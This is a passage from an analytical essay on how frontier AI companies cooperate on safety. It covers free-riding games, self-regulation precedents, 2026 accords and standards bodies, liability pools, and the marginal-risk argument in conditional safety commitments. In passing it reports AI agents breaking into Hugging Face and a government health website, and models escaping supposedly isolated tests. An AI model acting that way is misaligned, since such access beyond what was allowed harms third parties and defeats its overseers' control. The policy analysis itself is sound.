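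This fits the view that voters are hard to persuade, and it fits badly with the idea that only safeguards protected voters from large numbers of effective fakes. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because losing candidates might have lost by more without the adverts, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms. The analysts also gave impressions rather than measurements. Most importantly, many of the adverts were obviously artificial, including one that showed left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. The accord concerned fakes that people would mistake for reality, and the failure of absurd fakes is little evidence that realistic ones would fail too.

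The cost argument may also weaken. Kapoor and Narayanan were pricing simple images, recordings and edited clips. Older methods can doctor a photograph cheaply, but they can't produce a convincing film cheaply. An American maker of campaign adverts estimated that a scene that once cost $2 million to film can now be generated for $200,000, according to IBTimes UK.

The most likely explanation for 2024 is therefore that voters were hard to sway and that people who wanted to deceive them had cheaper ways to try. Safeguards probably prevented some fakes, but nobody has shown that this changed a result, and there is even less evidence that the accord added anything to what each company would have done alone. Nobody can fairly divide the credit among the 27 signatories until someone has estimated the total. Whatever kept the effects small in 2024, the danger may not have passed, because better tools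 could make persuasion or deception easier. An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told people who thought 2024 showed the danger was over to "wake up", according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

### Who spread the safety frameworks?

A similar dispute concerns influence over other companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven companies have since followed. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic may not deserve credit for all of this, because the other companies may have been responding to governments or planning something similar anyway.

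The similarities between the frameworks suggest imitation. Most of them set capability thresholds, and both SB 53 and the EU code now refer to thresholds or tiers of risk. A common source would explain this, but it need not be Anthropic. METR states in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023, before Anthropic tried it out. Simple copying would not explain why NVIDIA and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields, or why xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores.

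The timing suggests that governments deserve credit for the spread of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. METR's comparison covered three frameworks when it first appeared that August and twelve by December 2025. Ten of those twelve came from companies that had made the promise in Seoul. The other six companies that made it, including IBM and Samsung, were still missing from METR's list, so the promise alone was not enough to make a company publish.

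The hardest question is how many companies already intended to publish a framework. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, so some of the work behind the frameworks had begun before Anthropic published its own. Drafts and meeting notes from that summer could show how much further each company had planned to go, but none are public. If OpenAI would have published its framework three months later without Anthropic's example, then Anthropic's influence was to bring that publication forward by three months.

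On this evidence, Anthropic and METR probably shaped the frameworks, and governments probably persuaded several companies to publish them. Adding up the credit can also count the same framework twice, for example if Anthropic claims credit both for a law and for a framework that a rival wrote because of that law.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision may provide a clearer test of whether rivals imitate its safety measures. It introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. The reports contain much of the information that SB 53 and the EU code require, so a rival that starts publishing them may only be obeying the law. If a rival published its own roadmap, that would be better evidence of imitation.

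### Keeping a promise and having an effect

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on voluntary AI promises. It breaks the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

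The average score for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, was especially low, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir scores 0% in one place and 100% in the other. Both averages may be too low, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and a company that protects its weights without disclosing it scores zero.

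Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed what a company did. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, but Wang and colleagues observe that the market already rewards such reporting. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they did not make models that produce either. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signers' business practices already fit the commitments better.

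Suppose a large laboratory followed 24 of the 30 practices in a safety commitment before signing it and now follows 25, while a smaller developer has gone from 3 to 12. The laboratory scores 83% and the developer 40%. But the developer may have changed much more because of the commitment, which can explain at most one new practice at the laboratory and up to nine at the developer.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions within about six months of making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it. To show this, each company would also have to record what it was already doing when it signed. Even then, the report would show a change in conduct, which may or may not reduce harm. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the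 detection of child sexual exploitation. A measure of harm would have to count both the children the partnerships helped and those the encryption left unprotected.

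## Free-riding and the arrangements meant to prevent it

Companies are more tempted to free-ride on some safety measures than on others. The right remedy depends on how a measure's benefit grows as more companies take part.

### When not paying is always better

Suppose each of five companies can spend 10 on a safety measure, and each payment is worth 4 to every company, including the one that made it. If k companies pay, each payer ends up with 4k − 10 and each non-payer with 4k.

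| Companies that pay | Each payer gets | Each non-payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five pay, each gains 10. A company that stops paying saves 10 and loses only the 4 it got back from its own payment, so it ends up with 16 while the other four get 6 each. Each company is better off by 6 if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do, so if all five think only of their own gain, nobody pays and nobody gets anything. Economists call this a public goods game. With two players, it is the prisoner's dilemma.

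Preventing free-riding requires changing the payoffs. More trust would not help, because a company that is certain the others will pay still does better by not paying. A fine of more than 6 is enough if inspectors catch every free-rider, but it has to be more than 12 if they catch only half. A reward can also work. For example, every company will pay if doing so brings in new customers worth 7.

The table counts only what the companies gain. If they decide on that basis, they may fund less safety than the public would want, even if none of them free-rides.

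### When the problem is trust

Now suppose the measure is worth 20 to each company, but only if all five pay. A company that pays gains 10 if the other four also pay and loses 10 if any of them does not. A company that doesn't pay gets nothing either way. Paying is therefore the better choice when the chance that all four others will pay is above one half. If each of them pays with probability p, independently of the rest, the condition is

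p⁴ > 0.5, or p > 84%.

If each of the other four companies is 90% likely to pay, all four will pay about 66% of the time, and a company that pays gains 3.1 on average. If each is 80% likely to pay, all four will pay about 41% of the time, and a company that pays loses 1.8 on average. With ten companies instead of five, paying breaks even only if each of the others is about 93% likely to pay.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. No company gains by withholding its payment when the others pay, so a fine may be unnecessary if each can see that the others are paying. Limiting what a company can lose also helps. Suppose the companies pay in two instalments of 5 and can all stop if somebody misses the first. A company that paid the first instalment then loses 5 instead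 of 10, and each of the others needs to be only about 76% likely to pay for joining to be worthwhile.

Sharing reports of abusive accounts fits the public goods game, since each report adds to the shared benefit and a company can read the reports without sending any. The simplest remedy is to exclude companies that don't contribute, which a members-only channel like the Frontier Model Forum's could do. But those companies can't be kept from using a published test method or from benefiting when the public is safer.

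Refusing to help with weapons is closer to the stag hunt if attackers try every model until one helps. But the stag hunt assumes that each company receives the full benefit of success. If most of the victims would be strangers, a company may count only 8 of its 20, and then it loses 2 by contributing, even when it fully trusts the others to contribute. Most real measures also depend less on full participation than the stag hunt does, because protection at four companies out of five is usually worth something.

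The temptation to free-ride is strongest when a safety measure delays a product. A company that releases its model while its rivals are still testing theirs benefits from the safety their testing provides and may also take their customers.

### When customers, courts and reputation are enough

Companies make many products safe without any agreement among themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. If customers can tell which product is safer, they will pay more for it. A company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation, faces lawsuits and may bring regulation on itself. Drug companies gain a great deal by being early to market, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make them bear the cost of failures.

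Some AI executives think similar pressures already work in their industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September 2026 that laboratories have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

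These pressures are weaker for AI than for drugs. A customer can't judge the safety of a large neural network, and its developer may not be able to either. Many of the possible victims are not customers. Askell and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. If an AI accident did more damage than its developer could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only part of the harm.

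Concern for its reputation seems to have restrained OpenAI in 2026, but late. The company had an enormous reputation to protect, yet it had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At the end of September, after months of bad publicity, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, an expensive decision that no agreement required.

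Amodei no longer relies on competition alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, but concludes that the industry must also slow the pace at which it improves its models. Private motives are probably enough to make companies address faults that customers notice and can trace to one company, such as a chatbot that leaks their files, but they are least reliable for preventing rare harms to people who aren't customers.

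### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, use a game between two companies to ask when cooperation becomes likely. To cooperate here means to develop AI responsibly, and to defect means to fail to do so. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other defects, c if it defects and the other cooperates, and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

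p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose a is 10, b is −6, c is 8 and d is 0. The company should then cooperate only if p is above 75%. The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely, which are a higher p and a favorable change in each of the four payoffs. In this example, raising a or b by 4, or lowering c or d by 4, cuts the trust required from 75% to 50%.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed |
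|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect each other to cooperate | p rises | 75% |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both cooperate | a rises to 14 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A company loses less if it cooperates alone | b rises to −2 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by defecting alone | c falls to 4 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both defect | d falls to −4 | 50% |

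By the end of 2026, the downside of one company's accident for the others had grown the most. On 10 November, Australia's government published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The same day, it announced plans for mandatory safety rules covering every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). One company's accident may therefore expose all of them to a new regulator and "significant penalties".

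The shared benefit has also grown. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the industry's July support for a common testing body as an attempt to avoid another shutdown as chaotic as Fable 5's in June. Every developer would gain from knowing in advance which tests its model had to pass.

Trust is harder to judge. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would provide better evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have lasting access to a company's offices and systems, much as employees do, and could publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions. Rivals would then rely less on the company's word. Anthropic has committed to host such evaluators without waiting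 for others, which suggests that it risks little by adopting this measure alone.

A company that slows its research alone takes a much greater risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Investors might not forgive a company that gave up such a lead while its rivals carried on.

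The advantage a company gains by defecting is probably the biggest obstacle to cooperation. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small saving in time can change who is ahead. Amodei says that AI systems across the industry are now helping to build their successors, so a company that gains a few months by skipping precautions might use that time to get further ahead. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a game played only once.

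The model also treats defection as a choice, although Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company may defect unintentionally. For example, Irregular's supposedly isolated tests had internet access that nobody had decided to give them. Better incentives might have led someone to check the connection sooner, but only an inspection would have found it.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

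In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow common codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the US government's public register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. They found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

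In a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Such comparisons are difficult because companies with bad records may be keener to join, and the researchers could correct for this only statistically. But even if the true effect was zero, the programme did not do what its members had promised.

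In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO presents the results to the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

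INPO has also shown that it will confront a member. In 1987, the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left.

American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% two decades later. The increase partly reflects better operation, since plants with fewer faults shut down less often, but it doesn't measure the risk of a meltdown. INPO also wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. The government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that changes in ownership and competition raised operating performance by about 10%. Askell and colleagues say that observers generally consider INPO the more successful of the two schemes, which seems right,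 but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many accidents it prevented.

Inspection is one likely reason for the difference. Responsible Care's members largely assessed themselves during the 1990s, and the programme did not require outside certification until the mid-2000s. INPO sent people who knew how to run a reactor to inspect each one.

INPO also has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the institute's work and impose real penalties. Askell and colleagues, citing King and Lenox, suggest that self-regulation may need a regulator with these powers to succeed. Responsible Care had no explicit penalty for members that ignored its codes.

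Nuclear operators also had more to fear from one another's mistakes. They believed that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. A chemical company could more easily hope that the public would blame only the firm whose plant had leaked. US law also requires every nuclear operator to contribute to the compensation after a very costly accident at any plant. The limit on this contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million.

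Cooperation is harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators because AI developers compete with one another. In 1979, most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they could help one another without losing customers. Competition need not ruin an established safety scheme. When about half of the country's reactors later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse. But INPO and the regulator had been inspecting those plants for about two decades by then, whereas AI developers would have to build their institutions while competing.

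### Who checks, and what happens to defectors

Four arrangements from 2026 can be judged by the same questions.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who checks | What happens to defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Outside auditors that it certifies, and perhaps its own testers | Not yet set out |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An auditor hired by each company, and a committee of its board | No penalty announced |
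| Dumfries House Principles | Companies that chose to support them | No checker named | No penalty named |
| Illinois audit duty | Developers within the scope of the state's law | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | They break the law |

#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned authority's aims come closest to INPO's. The authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. It has this power because the government oversees it and brokers generally have to join.

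In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI body of this kind with a majority of independent experts on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. Companies could still free-ride during the voluntary stage, but the mandatory stage would largely prevent this in that market.

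On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun before Amodei's essay appeared that month, people familiar with them told The Information (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). A later report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of them had confirmed a launch by early December.

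The plan for a frontier AI standards body has lost its most important feature, federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had wanted this oversight but now intend to go ahead without it, after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new body would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and would decide which outside auditors are qualified. Without government backing, its most obvious sanction would be to expel a member, and an expelled member could still sell its models.

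Coverage is also uncertain. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the reporting, that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. The standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. If an attacker can use an excluded model instead, the founders' customers may pay for precautions that he avoids.

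One objection specific to this body is that it may be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because such agreements often hurt customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, where companies' failure to cooperate benefits their customers. A joint promise to delay new models could protect the public, or it could let the leading companies compete less and charge more.

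Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable, but the risk differs greatly between measures. An agreement on when to release models restricts competition directly, while companies that agree on how to check whether a test is connected to the internet can still compete over everything else. Any exemption should therefore name the safety work it covers and exclude discussion of prices, customers and product plans. Having a government official attend the discussions would make abuse harder.

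The other objection is that leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. Karpf doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all, and 李 reports fears within the industry that the new body could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers. Fixed costs make this a real danger, because a $5 million audit takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with $50 million. Hassabis's design partly addresses this by exempting start-ups and academic systems and giving open-source developers board seats.

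The founders might also make the rules too weak. In the public goods game, if they all spend 3 already, they could agree that everyone must spend 3. Every member would comply, and the agreement would achieve nothing. An independent majority on the board partly protects against both kinds of self-serving rule, provided that the companies don't choose all of the independent members.

#### The White House accord

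Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the authority's three founders signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls on its models, outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review its progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board should also meet by the end of January to review how well the company is complying. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls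 the deadlines binding, but the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold the committee meetings. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

The dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, though they can't as easily tell whether the auditor is good. Each company chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to please the company, and the results go to a committee of the company's board. At INPO, the results also go to other chief executives, who would suffer from an accident at a badly run plant. The accord would be stronger if each signatory had to show the auditor's main findings to the other five.

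#### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III launched these ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, after a meeting in Scotland in September and two months of confidential talks. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Amazon also sent an executive to the launch.

Some of the principles bear directly on free-riding. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they say developers and the companies that deploy their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that another passage calls for holding to account anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards. It adds that absolute limits on biological weapons, on AI systems that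 copy themselves and on attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement.

But the principles name nobody to hold companies to account. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. The principles may raise trust a little, since executives who have argued over a text for two months know more about one another's views, but the principles don't change what a company gains by defecting.

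#### Audits under state law

The lawyer Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois's law will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A company can't avoid these duties by declining to sign an agreement, which removes the simplest form of free-riding.

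Illinois auditors will check only whether a company has done what the law requires, so the audits can't be more demanding than the law. The first ones are also more than a year away, a long time in an industry where the leading models change every few months. Still, an auditor whose annual visit is required by law has a stronger position than one a company hires to keep a voluntary promise.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. Responsible Care lacked this kind of sanction, which would apply even to companies that refuse to join any voluntary body. None of the bills is law, and most measures in the toughest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

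### Liability and insurance

A government can order companies to take precautions, or it can make them pay for the harm that follows when they don't. In the public goods game, a company that free-rides saves 6. Suppose that its failure to pay also raises the yearly chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, and that the accident would do 200 of damage to outsiders. Expected damage then rises by 8. If the company has to compensate the victims in full, it loses 8 on average to save 6, so it does better to pay for the safety measure.

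That only works if the company has 200 to lose. If it would go bankrupt after paying 100, its expected loss is only 4, and free-riding is profitable again. Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the law requires cover for the full 200, an insurer that can tell careful companies from careless ones will charge a careless one about 8 more a year, whether or not an accident happens.

Companies could also share the liability, as nuclear operators do. If each of the five pays the first 75 of the damage it causes, and all five split the remaining 125 equally, at 25 each, the victims now receive the whole 200. An accident would cost the careless company 75 + 25 = 100, so its expected cost is still only 4, and the pool alone doesn't stop it from free-riding. But its neglect now costs each of the other four an expected 1 a year, so they have a reason to inspect it and to demand a surcharge of more than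 2, which would make carelessness unprofitable.

A pool of this kind can also compensate victims without establishing which company's AI model made the difference in an attack. Victims may be unable to prove this when the attacker has used several companies' models.

American law on liability for harm caused by AI is unsettled. The plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This goes further than the Dumfries House wording, under which a company could argue that nobody had foreseen what its model would do.

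Insurers would have trouble setting premiums. They can charge a careless driver more because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. They would have to rely on inspections, which is another reason to want good auditors. A pool would also have only five or six developers, and they could all suffer losses at the same time. When Irregular's faulty tests let models reach real systems, four of the largest developers were among its customers. The pool would therefore need reserves large enough to cover several claims at once, or a government willing to cover losses above some limit.

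## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allow the company to strengthen or relax its precautions depending on what other developers do. A conditional commitment can help companies cooperate, because none of them has to take a burdensome precaution alone. It can also give every company an excuse to wait for the others. The result depends largely on who decides whether the condition holds, and on what the company must do while nobody is sure.

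### What the three companies promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) divides that promise into the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to do some things regardless of anyone else, such as keeping its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

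An appendix adds promises for three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
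| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

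Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and warns that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Version 2.0, from February 2025, went further, saying that Google's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Google dropped that reservation from the parallel passage in version 3.1.

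Rivals still affect Google's decisions in more specific ways. When Google decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may consider that another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. It may also protect a model's weights less than the framework recommends, if the protection at least matches what others give similar models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

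- rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
- conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to class GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December, so the 2025 conditions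 seem to remain in force.

### The marginal-risk argument

All three policies leave room for an argument from marginal risk. A company that wants to release a dangerous model, or to relax a safeguard on one, can reason as follows:

1. A rival's model already gives equivalent help to people who want to do harm.
2. Those people would switch to it if this company refused them.
3. Refusing them therefore prevents little harm.
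4. Holding back would also cost the company money, staff and influence, which it could have used to make AI safer.

Companies can test the first premise. They can give the same dangerous task to several models, as Anthropic did with eight other models after Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. General test scores are not enough, because two models with the same average may differ greatly in chemistry. The models' help must also be equally easy to get. A model that requires the user to set up a cluster of computers is no substitute for a chatbot if the user is an amateur.

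The second premise is more plausible for an organised group than for casual offenders, many of whom will probably give up.

Even if both premises are mostly true, the third may be false. If equivalent help is available elsewhere for a share e of harmful requests, and a share w of the people making them would go and get it, refusing prevents

1 − e × w

of the harm. Suppose e is 80% and w is 70%. Refusing then prevents 44% of the harm, although most of the help is available elsewhere and most people would switch. If both shares are 95%, it still prevents about 10%, which could be worth a lot if the harm is a pandemic.

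The third step also works only for misuse. If an AI system sabotages the company that built it, or breaks out of a test and attacks a third party, the harm does not come from someone who could have used a rival's model instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the fact that equally capable models existed elsewhere did not make it any more likely that the break-in would have happened without OpenAI's agents. Google seems to recognise this difference, since it lists rival models as a factor when it assesses misuse, but not when it assesses the release or internal use of models that could automate AI research.

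The fourth premise is the hardest to test. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment has some merit, because a company that falls far behind has less money for research and less to teach its rivals. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company can still pull others towards safer practices when it isn't leading, though less powerfully, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A company that cites its influence should therefore subtract the harm from that acceleration.

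A company could also use influence as an excuse to release almost any model, however dangerous, as long as it expected to use its position well. To make the claim testable, the company would have to say what it expects to achieve by staying in front and report later whether it did.

### How every developer can cite the others

Suppose five developers have equally capable models with weak safeguards, and an attacker tries each model once. Each helps him 60% of the time, independently of the others. His chance of getting help from at least one is

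1 − 0.4⁵ = 99.0%.

If any one developer withdrew its model, the attacker's chance would fall only to 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%. Each developer can therefore accurately report that its model adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk, and deny nearly all of the blame for an attack. The five reported figures add up to less than 8 points, although the models together create a risk of 99%. By the same measure, developers that jointly prevent an attack can each claim all of the credit.

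Now suppose that a strong safeguard would cut each model's rate of helping him from 60% to 5%.

| Developers with the safeguard | Attacker's chance of success | Reduction from the latest adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | – |
| 1 | 97.6% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 94.2% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 86.3% | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 67.4% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 44.8 points |

A developer that considers only its marginal effect has little reason to adopt the safeguard first and a very strong reason to adopt it last. If all five reason this way, none will start, even though adopting it together would cut the risk by 76 points. The marginal-risk argument is correct for each row of the table, but a company that uses it to decide what to do assumes that the other four have already decided. That assumption is least safe for a leading company, because its rivals watch what it does.

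Small increases in risk can also add up over time. Suppose companies accept any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market. If each release adds 0.2 points, twenty releases would all pass and together add 4 points. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk would not prevent this if the company judges each adjustment separately. Its promise to stay more protective than the other developer is useful but sets only a weak limit. If a rival's protection falls from 90 to 10 on some scale, OpenAI could go down to 11, and a third company could then cite both to justify lowering its own.

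Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would solve this problem. Google and Anthropic already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. Google asks how much more a model helps an attacker than they could manage in a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks the same about a world where the best AI is from 2023. They could report the same comparison when they decide whether to accept a risk. Anthropic has gone part of the way by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

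### The case for not promising to stop alone

Anthropic's defence starts from the same collective problem, which one company cannot solve by refusing to take part. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In July, Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

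How much time an agreement to stop could add depends on the size of companies' leads. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead that stopped alone would be level with its nearest rival after three months. If all the leading American companies stopped together, they would have six to twelve months before Chinese developers caught up, which is two to four times as long. This estimate is rough because followers learn partly by copying the leader and might slow down when it stops.

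Cooperation can also reduce the security that AI companies need. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to keep out well-funded thieves, including governments. But it would base that level on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside one would not have to protect their model weights from each other.

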